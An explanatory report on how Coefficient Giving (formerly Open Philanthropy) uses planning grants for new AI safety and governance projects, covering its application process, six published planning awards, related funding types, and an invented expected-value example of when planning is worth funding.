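# Planning grants for new AI safety projects and organizations

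## What a planning grant is and where it fits in the funding process

A planning grant pays a person or team to work out what a new project or organization should be, before a funder decides whether to pay for the project itself. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has made such grants since 2017 in AI safety, which aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, and in AI governance, which covers the laws, policies and institutions that shape how companies and states develop AI.

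Planning grants pay founders to develop a plan before they seek larger funding. Someone who wants to start an institute that audits AI models, for example, cannot write a credible budget until they know which staff they need, what those staff would cost, who already does similar work and whether any AI company would give them access. Finding out can take months, and few people can work that long without pay. Funders have little reason to commit millions of dollars to an organization that has no plan.

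A planning grant pays for scoping, comes before the main funding decision, and carries no promise of a follow-on grant, the larger grant that may later pay for the project itself. Neither Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* nor its *Frequently Asked Questions* for founders formally defines the term, so this definition is based on how the funder uses it. The clearest example is a $25,000 grant to Percy Liang, a computer science professor at Stanford. According to Good Ventures, it paid for Liang's time while Open Philanthropy investigated whether to give his research group a much larger sum. A $24,350 grant to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, paid for scoping at an earlier stage, before anyone had settled on a project. Open Philanthropy described the work as "exploring possible projects" in AI governance.

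Liang's group did get the larger grant, but the planning grant was not a first instalment of it. The planning grant paid for time to make a decision that could have gone the other way.

### The funder

Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In its renaming announcement of 18 November, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had helped the couple give over $4 billion. It had also directed more than $100 million from other donors in 2024, and more than twice that in 2025 up to the announcement. The mission stayed the same, and the main structural change was that program areas became funds that other donors can pay into.

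The people who judge a proposal usually work for a different legal entity from the one that pays. Coefficient Giving LLC employs most of the staff and generally only recommends grants. An affiliated grantmaking entity or an outside partner, such as the Good Ventures Foundation or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, then runs its own legal checks and sends the money.

### From first application to payment

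The funder's staff find most grantees themselves. An investigator, the staff member who will lead the inquiry, talks to a person or organization and, if interested, writes a short note for senior colleagues before asking for anything detailed. Other grantees apply through a request for proposals (RFP), a public call that describes what the funder wants to support and how to apply. These applicants usually start with an expression of interest (EOI), a short form the funder uses to decide whether to invite a full proposal.

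Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, which closed in January 2026, set the times in the first two rows below. The remaining rows give Coefficient Giving's figures for a typical grant.

| Step | Applicant's time | Funder's time |
|---|---|---|
| Expression of interest | Up to 1 hour | Reply within 3 weeks, mostly within 1 |
| Full proposal | 2–6 hours | Reply within 3 weeks, often sooner |
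| Grant investigation | About 20 hours | 1–3 months; 4–6 for complex or multi-year grants |
| Conditional approval | Usually none | Often 1–2 weeks |
| Formal approval and payment | Details for legal checks | Median of 22 days for individuals and US nonprofits in 2024, 76 for universities abroad |

For an individual with a simple request, these figures add up to somewhere between 100 and 170 days from first form to money, if the funder uses its full three weeks at each of the early steps. (The payment figure is rough: the funder describes the count as starting at conditional approval in one place and at formal approval in another.)

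Most of the work happens during the investigation. The investigator asks what the applicant wants to do, why it would matter, what could go wrong, and how the applicant would use grants of different sizes. In the governance RFP, applicants could still change the proposal and settle the final budget at this stage. The investigator then makes the case to a manager and senior leadership. Once they agree, the grant is conditionally approved. Over 99.5% of conditionally approved grants have been paid, but the funder cannot legally guarantee the money until the paying entity has finished its own process.

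Other calls use different steps. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, a 2025 call for technical work, began with a 300-word expression of interest (EOI), and the funder aimed to decide within about two months. For small grants, a written plan and a short video call were likely to be enough. Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, which covers training, events and similar work, uses one application form and no EOI. The funder expects to make most decisions within three months.

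The short times at the top of the table apply only to applicants who already have a plan. The governance RFP's one-hour estimate was for people who already had a plan they were excited about, and its estimate of two to six hours was for people who had already figured out the details. An applicant without a plan would have to do months of work first.

A planning grant can pay for that work before there is a full proposal to judge, as with the think tank's exploration of possible projects, or during the investigation, as with Liang. Most applicants can spare twenty unpaid hours for calls and emails, but designing a research program for a whole group takes far longer, and the $25,000 paid for that time.

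A planning grant also needs approval, and if it had to go through every step in the table, a founder might wait five months to start planning. Certain senior staff can instead use a faster process to recommend "discretionary" grants from a small pool, without the standard approval process. Grants of around $25,000 seem like natural candidates, although the published records of the two grants above do not show how they were approved.

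The follow-on grant requires a separate decision. Coefficient Giving sometimes skips the first internal review when it renews a grant at a similar size, but this would rarely apply because a follow-on grant is normally much larger than the planning grant. However, the founder starts the second investigation with a better plan and an investigator who already knows the work.

### Paying someone who has no organization

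Many founders at the planning stage have no legal entity. Coefficient Giving can arrange for one of its partners to pay them as individuals, and in 2024 the median time to payment was the same as for US nonprofits. The main extra burden is that the law often requires individuals to submit brief reports, while the funder does not ask most grantees for formal ones.

Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* requires an organization to be legally formed and to have a bank account in the legal grantee's name before it can be funded. The organization can receive a grant before it has tax-exempt status, but the checks are stricter and the grant takes longer. For nonprofits outside the United States, the checks commonly take 45 to 90 days.

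A project with no legal entity can use a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives and administers the grant for it. This can simplify the funder's checks. If the sponsor is an American charity with 501(c)(3) status, the standard tax exemption for charities, the funder usually just looks it up in the tax authority's database. The founder can begin work under the sponsor's legal status and incorporate later, or never. Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team also required only the sponsored project, not the whole sponsor, to meet its minimum standards for organizational policies. Some funding platforms provide the sponsor themselves. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* offers fiscal sponsorship to individuals whose work the platform judges to be charitable.

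Under Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving's September 2026 call for founders, individuals and teams can receive pre-seed funding, the first tier, before they set up a legal entity. For seed funding, which pays to launch and grow an organization, they need a legal entity or a fiscal sponsor, or must be ready to arrange one quickly.

Two of Coefficient Giving's rules for institutional grantees matter more for planning than for most work. A grant cannot cover costs from before its effective date, so it cannot repay a team for planning it has already done. A grantee with restricted money must return whatever is left at the end of the grant or ask for an extension, so a team that decides after four months that it should not start its organization would have to return the remaining money unless the funder agreed to a new use for it.

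### Neighbouring kinds of funding

The most similar program, Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding*, is for people who want to change careers. It funds graduate study, unpaid internships, independent study and "exploration periods" for individuals at any career stage. Applicants have to explain how the activity will help them into a career that could reduce global catastrophic risks. The written application is short, with a 250-word proposal, a 250-word personal statement, a rough budget and a CV.

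A career grant can succeed even when the recipient abandons the original plan. Bryce Cai, for example, received support for three to six months of transition into technical AI safety research. He planned to spend the time on introductory projects, but the biosecurity organization SecureBio offered him an internship, which he took instead, and he later joined full-time. If a planning grant had ended the same way, the funder would have had no project to consider and no finding about whether the project was a good idea.

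The Century Fellowship went further in backing the person. It supported people early in their careers for two years, with base funding from $100,000 a year, and did not require a specific project. The funder explained in *The Century Fellowship*, a Coefficient Giving page from the Open Philanthropy years, that it would mainly evaluate the candidate rather than the planned activities and expected plans to change a lot. Fellows could also get seed money for a start-up, including pay for up to five full-time collaborators, so the fellowship could cover both the search for an idea and the first steps of carrying it out. Applications closed in September 2023. Open Philanthropy had come to think that grants that were shorter, tied to specific activities, or both made more sense in almost all cases. A planning grant fits that description well, though the funder did not mention planning grants.

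Seed funding is for projects that already have a plan and a founding team. In the 2026 call, it ranges from $2 million to $20 million over 18 to 36 months. The pre-seed tier below it offers $200,000 to $2 million over 9 to 18 months, "usually structured as research or planning grants". A planning grant is therefore one form of pre-seed funding, and some pre-seed grants will pay for a first piece of research instead.

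A grant's size does not show which kind it is. The governance RFP stated a preference for first grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year to carry out projects, which is close to the pre-seed range. Outside AI, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for new funds in global health and wellbeing sets its pre-seed range at $200,000 to $10 million.

General support is the furthest from a planning grant. It is money that an established organization may spend as it sees fit, and the funder sets a higher standard for it than for project grants because there is more to assess. The funder looks for a record of success and for future plans that resemble past work, and a new founder has neither. But an organization need not be a separate legal entity to qualify. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals*, an earlier version of the governance call, counted university labs and fiscally sponsored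 projects as organizations.

### A hard case

A researcher's request for six months' pay to decide whether to found an institute or join one resembles the examples Coefficient Giving gives for its career program, such as a former senior engineer at an AI company who spends six months on study and career exploration. The governance RFP also directed individuals seeking money for exploration periods to the career program. But Coefficient Giving's call for founders recommends talking to people who may already be working on a problem before starting something new, and describes this as a good use of pre-seed time. It adds that a founder may end up proposing a new team inside an existing organization. Coefficient Giving therefore treats joining an existing organization as an acceptable result of both career grants and pre-seed grants.

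Whether this is a planning grant or career funding depends on the question the six months are meant to answer. If the researcher has a particular institute in mind and spends the time working out its research agenda, its costs, its likely staff and which groups already work in the area, it is a planning grant. It is still a planning grant if the researcher decides to join another group instead, because the funder has learned something about the proposed institute. If the researcher has no particular institute in mind and wants to find out where their skills would be most useful, the six months will only help them choose their next job, so the money is career funding. A rough check is whether another founder could use the results if the researcher walked away.

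Real requests will often mix the two, and the budget may then determine which kind of grant the applicant gets. Six months of one person's salary would probably fall below the $200,000 floor for pre-seed funding, and six months is shorter than the 9 to 18 months that tier is meant to cover. A researcher with a serious plan for an institute could well get a career grant for that reason alone, and a count of grants labelled "planning" would miss that grant.

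## Planning grants in the published records

Open Philanthropy has published at least six awards in AI safety and AI governance that paid for planning. They total $359,657, and the largest, at $118,307, is below the $200,000 at which pre-seed funding starts in 2026. Four are labeled "planning grant". The other two are a contract to explore possible projects and a grant for exploration and proposals.

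| Recipient | Date | Amount | What the money bought | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford University, for Percy Liang | March 2017 | $25,000 | Time in the funder's investigation | $1,337,600 over four years |
| Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), Stanford | Probably September 2020 | $67,000 | A search for projects | $365,361 for work on AI and strategic stability |
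| Rice, Hadley, Gates and Manuel | September 2020 | $25,000 | A search for projects | Unclear |
| Center for a New American Security | October 2020 | $24,350 | A search for projects | Several grants, with no stated link |
| Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) | By May 2021 | $118,307 | A search for projects | Unclear |
| Atlas Computing | Probably 2025 | $100,000 | Exploration and written proposals | A draft proposal, still looking for funders in February 2026 |

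### Time in the funder's investigation

The grant for Liang's time is the best documented of the six, because the funder also published a long page about the larger grant that followed. According to Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang*, the follow-on grant of May 2017 was $1,337,600 and ran from July 2017 to July 2021. That is 53.5 times the planning grant. It provided roughly $320,000 to $350,000 a year and supported about three graduate students as well as Liang, who planned to spend about 20% of his research time on the work.

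During the investigation, the funder asked Liang to describe the problems he planned to work on, why they mattered and how he might make progress. His initial topics included protecting machine learning systems from adversarial attacks, checking that a system is implemented correctly, getting systems to recognize what they do not know, and using natural language to tell a system what to aim for. Two of the funder's technical advisors reviewed the proposal and recommended the grant, although they disagreed with Liang, and with each other, about the value of some parts.

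The planning did not produce a fixed research agenda. Open Philanthropy thought it would be more valuable to leave Liang's directions fairly open and keep discussing them, with a check-in about every six months. The $25,000 grant therefore seems to have given the funder a well-informed judgment of Liang and his ideas more than a plan it could hold him to. This happened quickly, as the two grants were awarded only two months apart.

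Open Philanthropy later recommended another $1,500,000 over three years for Liang's research on AI safety and alignment. Its *Stanford University LLM Cyberoffense Benchmark* grant added $2,937,000 for a Liang-led test of AI agents' cybersecurity abilities. That money came through a request for proposals on a different subject, so there is little basis for attributing it to the planning grant.

### Searches for projects

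Luke Muehlhauser, a grant investigator at Open Philanthropy, led the four awards that paid for a search. Three had nearly the same brief, to explore possible projects on the risk of AI accidents in the context of technology competition. Open Philanthropy recommended $67,000 for this to CISAC, a security research center at Stanford, and $118,307 to CSIS, a Washington think tank. It updated the CSIS figure in May 2021. The consulting firm Rice, Hadley, Gates and Manuel received a $25,000 contract in September 2020, according to Longterm Wiki's *Rice, Hadley, Gates and Manuel LLC — AI Accident Risk and Technology Competition*, which reproduces the funder's text. Open Philanthropy seems to have had a problem it wanted people to work on but no particular project in mind, and asked several institutions what they might do.

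The search at CISAC probably led to a funded project. Open Philanthropy later recommended $365,361 for the center to study hypothetical scenarios involving AI and strategic stability, the conditions that keep nuclear-armed states from attacking each other. It said this grant followed its September 2020 support, which is presumably the planning grant. If so, the later grant was about 5.5 times as large. The topic had shifted somewhat from accidents, as one might expect after a real search, but Open Philanthropy did not say that the exploration produced the scenarios project.

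The Center for a New American Security later received far more than CISAC did, but the case for crediting its planning grant is weaker because Open Philanthropy was already funding AI work there. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Outreach on Technological Risk* lists $400,352 in September 2018 for outreach led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary. *Center for a New American Security — AI and Security Projects* lists another $116,744 in October 2020, the same month the center received its $24,350 planning grant to look for more AI work.

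Two later grants could have come out of the search. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security Risks from Militarized AI* describes the first, $101,187 over 18 months for a working group on military uses of AI, in which experts from the United States, Russia, China and Europe would investigate steps states could take to prevent miscalculation and conflict. Longterm Wiki's *Center for a New American Security — Risks from Militarized AI* dates this grant to September 2021, eleven months after the planning grant. The second, in July 2022, was $5,149,398 over three years for AI policy and governance, according to Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance*.

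The 2022 grant is 211 times the size of the planning grant, but the ratio means little. The funder updated the amount in April 2024, so the total may differ from what it first approved, and neither later record mentions the planning grant. The working group is more likely to have come from the search, because it is a single project of the kind a small exploration could find, but this is still a guess.

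### Written proposals

Atlas Computing is a research nonprofit that studies whether formal specifications (precise statements of what a system must do) could help steer future AI models. Good Ventures' *Atlas Computing — Research Exploration* lists $100,000 for Atlas to explore topics in technical AI safety and develop concrete project proposals for possible future funding. This is the only published planning grant whose stated purposes include written proposals.

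The award date is blank in that record. Open Philanthropy probably made the grant in 2025, because the description closely matches what Atlas was doing that spring. In April, Evan Miyazono wrote in *Atlas Computing updates* (2025) that the group was building up proposals that Atlas or other experts could pursue.

By November 2025 Atlas had a new strategy, and Miyazono shared a public list of opportunities to create new organizations, with possible solutions and the skills each would need. In February 2026 Miyazono described a draft proposal and budget that Atlas was showing to funders. Atlas planned to hire a small team that would start from a neglected problem, design the solution most likely to work, and then recruit people to carry it out. It had listed about 20 challenges in cybersecurity alone as starting points. Miyazono also asked readers to tell him about any open call Atlas should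 apply for, so Atlas evidently did not yet have the money to carry out the plan.

Atlas's public accounts do not show whether Coefficient Giving has paid for any of this. Open Collective's *Atlas Computing* page showed $2,070,077 raised by April 2026, with neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving among the named contributors. The total included $360,000 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which is one of the partners that pay out Coefficient Giving's grants but also pays out money for many other donors. Even the original $100,000 cannot be identified with confidence.

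### Borderline cases

Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totaling $203,959 to the AI Safety Hub, a new organization, for initial development costs and for several contractors to work on AI safety projects. Some of the development money may well have paid for planning, but Open Philanthropy published no breakdown. The grants were closer to a small round of seed funding than to planning grants, because the Hub already had a director, Century Fellow Julia Karbing, and a purpose, building the AI safety movement, and part of the money was for project work.

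The next grant was much smaller, at £37,359 (about $47,359). Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Hub Safety Labs* dates the first support to September 2022 and says the new grant was for a program that matched students with research mentors. In summer 2023 the program ran for 12 weeks with five teams, whose members worked unpaid because of what AI Safety Hub called "funding constraints". Three teams got papers into workshops, and the other two had papers under review.

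The program then changed its name to London AI Safety Research (LASR) Labs, as it explained when recruiting for 2024. Open Philanthropy's *LASR Labs Fellowship Program* lists a grant of £230,010 (about $288,732), more than the Hub's first two grants combined. LASR Labs became part of Arcadia Impact, a London organization that runs several training programs. In an interview with Gaspar, Arcadia's co-director Joe Hardie discussed Arcadia's reliance on Open Philanthropy, its main funder. In 2026 LASR Labs was recruiting for a cohort to start in January 2027, offering each participant £15,000 for living costs. Most of this history does not appear in the records of the AI Safety Hub's own grants.

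Open Philanthropy's *Electronic Frontier Foundation — Artificial Intelligence Scenarios and Social Impacts* (2016) describes an older grant of $199,000 for "preliminary work" led by Peter Eckersley on policy questions about progress in AI. The grant paid for a first piece of research, and the record doesn't mention a later project that the work would help plan, so Liang's grant is still the earliest clear case.

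### Who received the money

All six planning awards went to institutions, even when one person did the planning. Stanford received the $25,000 that paid for Liang's time, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation received the money for Eckersley's work. Neither grant would appear in a search of the databases for grants to individuals.

The recipients were also established organizations or people who worked for them. None of the six awards went to a founder without an organization, although Coefficient Giving's 2026 call accepts such founders. The AI Safety Hub is the one new organization here, and its grants paid for more than planning. The records are therefore better evidence that Open Philanthropy would pay existing institutions to think about new projects than that it would pay someone to design a new organization.

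### What the records cannot show

Some planning money is missing from the grant databases. Open Philanthropy did not typically publish pages for contractor agreements, according to its own note, which Longterm Wiki reproduces. Its contract with Rice, Hadley, Gates and Manuel was an exception. There may be other contracts like it, since a contract is a natural way to pay for a few months of exploration. Outside databases do not fill this gap. Manifund's *Trace* collects AI safety grants only from public sources, and the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* could not give a total for nonpublic grants in the field.

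Labels cause a smaller problem. A search for "planning grant" misses both Atlas and the consulting contract, and "scoping" returns grants in other fields, such as one to the drone-delivery company Zipline in Open Philanthropy's *Scientific Innovation Tools and Techniques*.

None of the six records describes a plan that the recipient dropped or the funder rejected. Perhaps there were none, but funders may also be more likely to publish successes. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Percy Liang Planning Grant* reports that the larger grant went ahead, so the funder wrote or revised that page after it had decided. If it had turned Liang down, it might have published less, or nothing. Grantees' staff also reviewed many of these pages before publication, which makes a frank account of a failed plan less likely. It would therefore be a mistake to report a success rate of two in six based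 on the two fairly clear follow-on grants, to Liang and to CISAC.

It is also unclear what would have happened without the planning money. Open Philanthropy was already considering Liang for a much larger grant, and it had funded the Center for a New American Security for two years. Both might have received their later grants anyway, perhaps more slowly or with weaker plans. The funder can commit large sums without a separate planning stage. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes an initial grant of $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman establish an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The funder approved it 12 days after the first conversation. Measuring the effect of a planning grant would require comparing its recipients with similar people who planned without one, but the grant databases list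 only people and institutions that got money.

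## Why the funder pays for planning, and when it does not

None of Coefficient Giving's recent calls for proposals makes a general case for planning grants. Readers have to infer its reasons from remarks in several calls, some of them outside AI safety. Its attitude to founders also changed. In early 2025 it warned people proposing new research organizations to expect a higher bar, but by September 2026 it was offering a bounty for referrals to people who might start one.

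### From a higher bar to a call for founders

| Call | Grant sizes | New organizations |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, early 2025 | Mostly $50,000 to $5 million | Possible, with a higher bar than other grants |
| AI governance, closed January 2026 | First grants preferably $200,000 to $2 million a year | Discouraged if their aims were broad |
| Global health and transformative AI, closed August 2026 | From under $100,000 to $10 million | Especially welcome |
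| Project Tailwind, opened September 2026 | $200,000 to $2 million for pre-seed funding, more for later tiers | The purpose of the call |

Coefficient Giving's page for the technical call, written when the funder was called Open Philanthropy, lists five kinds of grant, from research expenses such as computing power to funding for a new research institute. A new institute, or a new team at an existing one, would need more due diligence than the rest. None of the five was for planning. The funder was open to other kinds of grant, so an applicant could still have asked for six months' salary to plan an institute, but the call did not invite such requests.

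In the governance call, Coefficient Giving discouraged new organizations with "broad or multifaceted objectives". It thought a new organization should start with a focused mission, get good at it, and expand later, though it would consider a new entity that housed one well-defined project. It preferred a first grant of one or two years, after which it would consider a renewal, possibly a larger one. It might add money early if the project was clearly working. Paying for a small version of the project itself and seeing how it goes is another way for a funder to handle uncertainty. Coefficient Giving also wanted projects that needed less than $200,000 a year to apply to other funders first, and to come back if those funders refused.

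Project Tailwind takes a very different approach to founders. In *About Project Tailwind*, Coefficient Giving argues that AI safety has basic problems "that no one owns", that it needs institutions to take them on, and that talent is the bottleneck. Pre-seed funding pays founders to develop an idea, build a team and test their approach over 9 to 18 months. Coefficient Giving tells founders not to wait until the money runs out to apply for seed funding, and someone who has tested a few ideas and made headway with one might apply within three months. Promising candidates for pre-seed funding submit a proposal and pitch to staff in a short meeting, and Coefficient Giving aims to decide and pay soon afterwards.

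Tailwind still has a floor of $200,000. The global health call had a tier for "exploratory" grants of less than $100,000, and Coefficient Giving said it would fund scoping studies and prototypes of future work, among other things. Four of the six published planning awards in AI safety and governance were for less than that limit. Exploratory applicants would get a decision from a single form, while applicants for more than $1 million would also have to write a full proposal.

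However, the call did not cover catastrophic risks from AI, and most of its exploratory examples were studies of a problem, such as a map of which stages of drug development AI could speed up. The example closest to planning an organization was a design study for a global institution that would bring AI's benefits to the poor. It was in the top tier, above $1 million. Planning an institution that large is a big project, and the team would have to work out its governance, legal basis and politics before launch.

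### The argument and its premises

Coefficient Giving explains pre-seed money most plainly in its 2026 call for people to run new grantmaking funds in global health, which it calls Launchpad Funds. It says the goal of the pre-seed phase is to learn about a fund and reduce the risk of scaling it up. It expects many managers to find problems with their original proposals, and says that winding down will sometimes make more sense than continuing. Applicants have to name the key uncertainties they would resolve through scoping.

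Put more generally, the argument has four premises:

- The funder cannot tell from an early proposal whether a project is good.
- Some months of planning would help it tell.
- The planning costs little compared with the project.
- The funder will act on what it learns, which includes refusing the larger grant.

Coefficient Giving warns Tailwind founders that AI safety experts disagree on fundamental assumptions, that a nonprofit cannot use revenue growth to tell whether its work is succeeding, and that the prevention of a catastrophe is nearly impossible to measure.

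Those difficulties also make it harder to believe that planning reveals much. If an organization that has run for five years cannot show that it reduced the risk of a catastrophe, a founder with nine months and a draft budget certainly cannot. Planning can answer narrower, practical questions, such as whether the founder can recruit anyone good. The funder says that pre-seed money helps founders validate an approach, but it does not estimate how well planning separates good projects from bad ones, so that part of the premise is an inference.

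The low cost of planning is also an inference, in this case from published figures. The minimum and maximum of Tailwind's pre-seed range are each a tenth of those for its seed range, and Percy Liang's planning grant was under 2% of the grant that followed. But Tailwind's pre-seed range ends at $2 million, where its seed range begins, so one founder could receive as much for planning as another receives to launch, and planning would no longer be a small expense by comparison.

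Coefficient Giving has stated only half of the last premise for AI safety. It tells Tailwind founders that it will consider more money as soon as the work goes well. It has discussed winding down, and said that pre-seed money does not commit it to a later grant, only in its global health call. It would be odd if the AI team took the opposite view, but the Tailwind FAQ does not cover this.

If planning shows that a project is promising, the funder still needs money to support it when the plan is finished. Chen (2026) asked in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter passed on a 10% estimate from the AI model Claude, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that major AI safety funders, including Dustin Moskovitz, have a lot of their wealth tied to AI. A founder who finished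 an excellent plan just after such a crash might find nobody able to fund the project.

Apart from its use in screening, planning money may be worth spending if good proposals are scarce, because it produces more of them. Peter Favaloro, who made technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that when staff looked for opportunities they were missing, they were somewhat surprised by how few excellent, "shovel-ready" grants they found.

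### An invented example

The premises do not establish how uncertain a project has to be before planning is worth the money. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a project costs $2 million and is worth $6 million if it is good and nothing if it is bad. A $100,000 planning grant lets the funder flag 80% of good projects as promising, but also leads it to flag 20% of bad ones. The funder then pays for a project only if it was flagged.

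Suppose first that the project has a 30% chance of being good. If the funder pays for it directly, the expected result is 0.3 × $6 million − $2 million, a loss of $0.2 million. If the funder pays for planning first, there is a 24% chance that the project is good and gets flagged (0.3 × 0.8) and a 14% chance that it is bad and gets flagged anyway (0.7 × 0.2). The funder therefore pays the $2 million 38% of the time:

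0.24 × $6 million − 0.38 × $2 million − $0.1 million = $0.58 million

The funder should turn this project down if no planning has been done, but a project flagged by planning has a 63% chance of being good, which easily justifies the price.

Planning takes time, though. If the delay cuts the value of a good project by a fifth, to $4.8 million, the expected gain falls to $0.29 million. The table shows the same calculations at three starting probabilities.

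| Chance the project is good | Fund directly | Plan first | Plan first, with delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −$0.2 million | $0.58 million | $0.29 million |
| 50% | $1 million | $1.3 million | $0.82 million |
| 80% | $2.8 million | $2.38 million | $1.61 million |

At 80%, direct funding is better even if planning causes no delay. The planning stage would reject 32% of projects, and half of those would be good. A project with a 50% chance of being worth $6 million is still worth $2 million, so a sensible funder would fund it despite the bad result. The $100,000 spent on planning would therefore have no screening value, because no result could change the decision.

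If planning causes no delay, planning first is the best choice when the chance of a good project is between about 14% and 63%. With the delay, that range shrinks to about 19% to 45%. The funder should refuse outright below the range and pay for the project above it.

The result depends heavily on how accurate the planning is. If it flagged 60% of good projects and 40% of bad ones, the gain at a 30% chance would drop from $0.58 million to $0.06 million, before any delay. The example also assumes that planning only sorts projects and never improves them, which leaves out Favaloro's point and may understate the value of planning grants for founders with half-formed ideas.

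### Scarce grantmakers

The example accounts only for money, but AI safety funders may be shorter of staff. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide work as AI safety grantmakers. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main constraint on scaling its impact. Its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and in September 2026 it was on track to commit over $1 billion that year. Committing $1 billion in grants of $100,000 would take 10,000 grants.

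The invented example shows why this pushes a funder toward larger grants. At a 30% chance of a good project, planning first requires 1.38 investigations on average, one for the planning grant and a second 38% of the time. The expected gain is about $0.42 million per investigation. If every sum in the example were ten times larger and the investigations took no longer, the gain would be $4.2 million for the same effort. Larger grants usually take longer to investigate, but probably not ten times longer.

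One reply is to spend less time on each small grant, as the global health call did in its exploratory tier. The AI team has also simplified its procedure, so a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator. Lighter scrutiny means more mistakes, but a mistake on a $100,000 planning grant is cheap, and the funder can review the project again before it pays for anything large.

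The AI team has mostly made early grants bigger instead. It also closed the governance call, partly to free staff to work on gaps they had identified themselves. When staff think an organization should exist, they now see it as part of their job to help create it. Pre-seed money suits that approach because staff may well find the right person before anyone has written a plan.

### Requests that fall between funders

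A $60,000 request for four months of planning would have fallen below the governance call's preferred range, and is too small for Tailwind. The governance call suggested trying other funders, but some of them have similar ranges. For example, Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, an autumn 2026 call for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer, put most grants between $100,000 and $2 million. If each funder expects another to take the small requests, no funder will seriously consider some of the good ones.

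The gap is narrower than the ranges suggest, because most of the ranges are preferences rather than limits. Coefficient Giving's capacity-building program for training and events also accepts requests for small grants to individuals. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call*, a summary of the program for the university's researchers, reports an average grant of around $300,000 but notes that sizes vary widely. This flexibility helps someone who wants to plan a fellowship or a course more than someone who wants to plan a research institute, now that the technical and governance calls have both closed.

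The founder could also ask for more. Coefficient Giving wants Tailwind budgets to pay founders properly and compete for top talent, and two people on good salaries for nine months could easily cost $200,000. Open Philanthropy once recommended the same amount so that David Coman-Hidy and Andrea Gunn could plan the strategy, structure and first projects of an organization to support farm animal welfare groups.

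With the invented numbers, a higher minimum grant costs the funder fairly little. If the planning grant were $200,000 instead of $100,000, the gain at a 30% chance would fall from $0.58 million to $0.48 million, or from $0.29 million to $0.19 million with the delay. The higher minimum hurts founders who need only a small sum to test an idea for a few months. Some will inflate their requests, and others will probably not apply.

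### Delay, and two large early grants

Delay is the most serious objection to planning grants, given the funder's own views. Coefficient Giving thinks transformative AI could arrive within the next few years. It also points out that organizations need time to hire and expand, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. An 18-month planning period could use up much of the time in which a new institute would be useful. In the invented example, if the chance of a good project is 50%, a delay that destroys one eighth of the value cancels the advantage of planning first.

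The funder can shorten the delay without giving up the planning, either by offering an early route to seed funding, as Tailwind does, or by letting planning run alongside the investigation, as it did for Liang. In the Launchpad call, Coefficient Giving says it may make smaller grants to promising applicants for its larger tier while it continues to evaluate them for the full amount. The founder can then start at once, and the funder can still decline to give the full amount.

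The funder can also commit a large sum straight away. Resolution, a nonprofit for research on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), launched with a plan to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million and employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands 160M commitment* (2026) reports that it was established in June 2026 and announced $160 million from Coefficient Giving in the second week of July. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says the process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. The grant was the funder's largest for AI safety to date.

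The founders had unusually strong records. Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body whose alignment team had run a £30 million research program, and others came from Timaeus, an established alignment research group. The research was much less certain, and Resolution wrote that all of its research bets could fail. Coefficient Giving presumably had more confidence in the people than in any particular line of work, and it would have learned little from a few months of planning about whether the theory would succeed. But $52 million of the $160 million grant, almost a third, still depends on hiring success and computing needs, and a planning grant might have provided some of the evidence about them.

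The other case is the $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's Mathematical AI Safety Institute. *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported that the institute will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work with AI researchers. Tsimerman had won the Fields Medal, the leading prize for young mathematicians, that July. Coefficient Giving called the $10 million an initial grant, so it may also be a first stage, though it is five times Tailwind's maximum for pre-seed work.

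Neither project seems to have had an earlier planning grant. Resolution mentions none in its launch post or funding announcement, and neither Hemmadi nor Coefficient Giving mentions one for Tsimerman. Judging by the dates, Coefficient Giving had little time to make one, especially for Tsimerman's institute, which it approved 12 days after first discussing it. Another donor could have paid for some early work without disclosing it.

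Both teams also had less need of a planning grant. Resolution's founders came from senior research jobs, and Tsimerman had taken leave from the University of Toronto to work on AI safety at OpenAI, so they could probably develop their plans while someone else paid their salaries. They also had reputations that the funder could judge before it saw a detailed budget. A planning grant is more likely to affect what founders do if they are less established and would have to quit a job to find out whether an idea works.

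## What founders report and what studies of early grants found

None of the recipients of the six published planning awards seems to have written publicly about how they used the money, and founders rarely use the term "planning grant". The best substitutes are newsletters from Atlas Computing, whose award paid for written proposals, and accounts by people who did similar work with other funders' money. Most of these accounts appeared on LessWrong or the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, discussion sites that many people in AI safety read.

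### Atlas Computing before and after

Atlas Computing was already running when Open Philanthropy recommended its $100,000 grant. According to *Announcing Atlas Computing*, the organization formed in October 2023 and raised nearly $1 million, mostly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the technology company Protocol Labs. Its two staff planned to build prototypes around Safeguarded AI, a research program at the British government agency ARIA.

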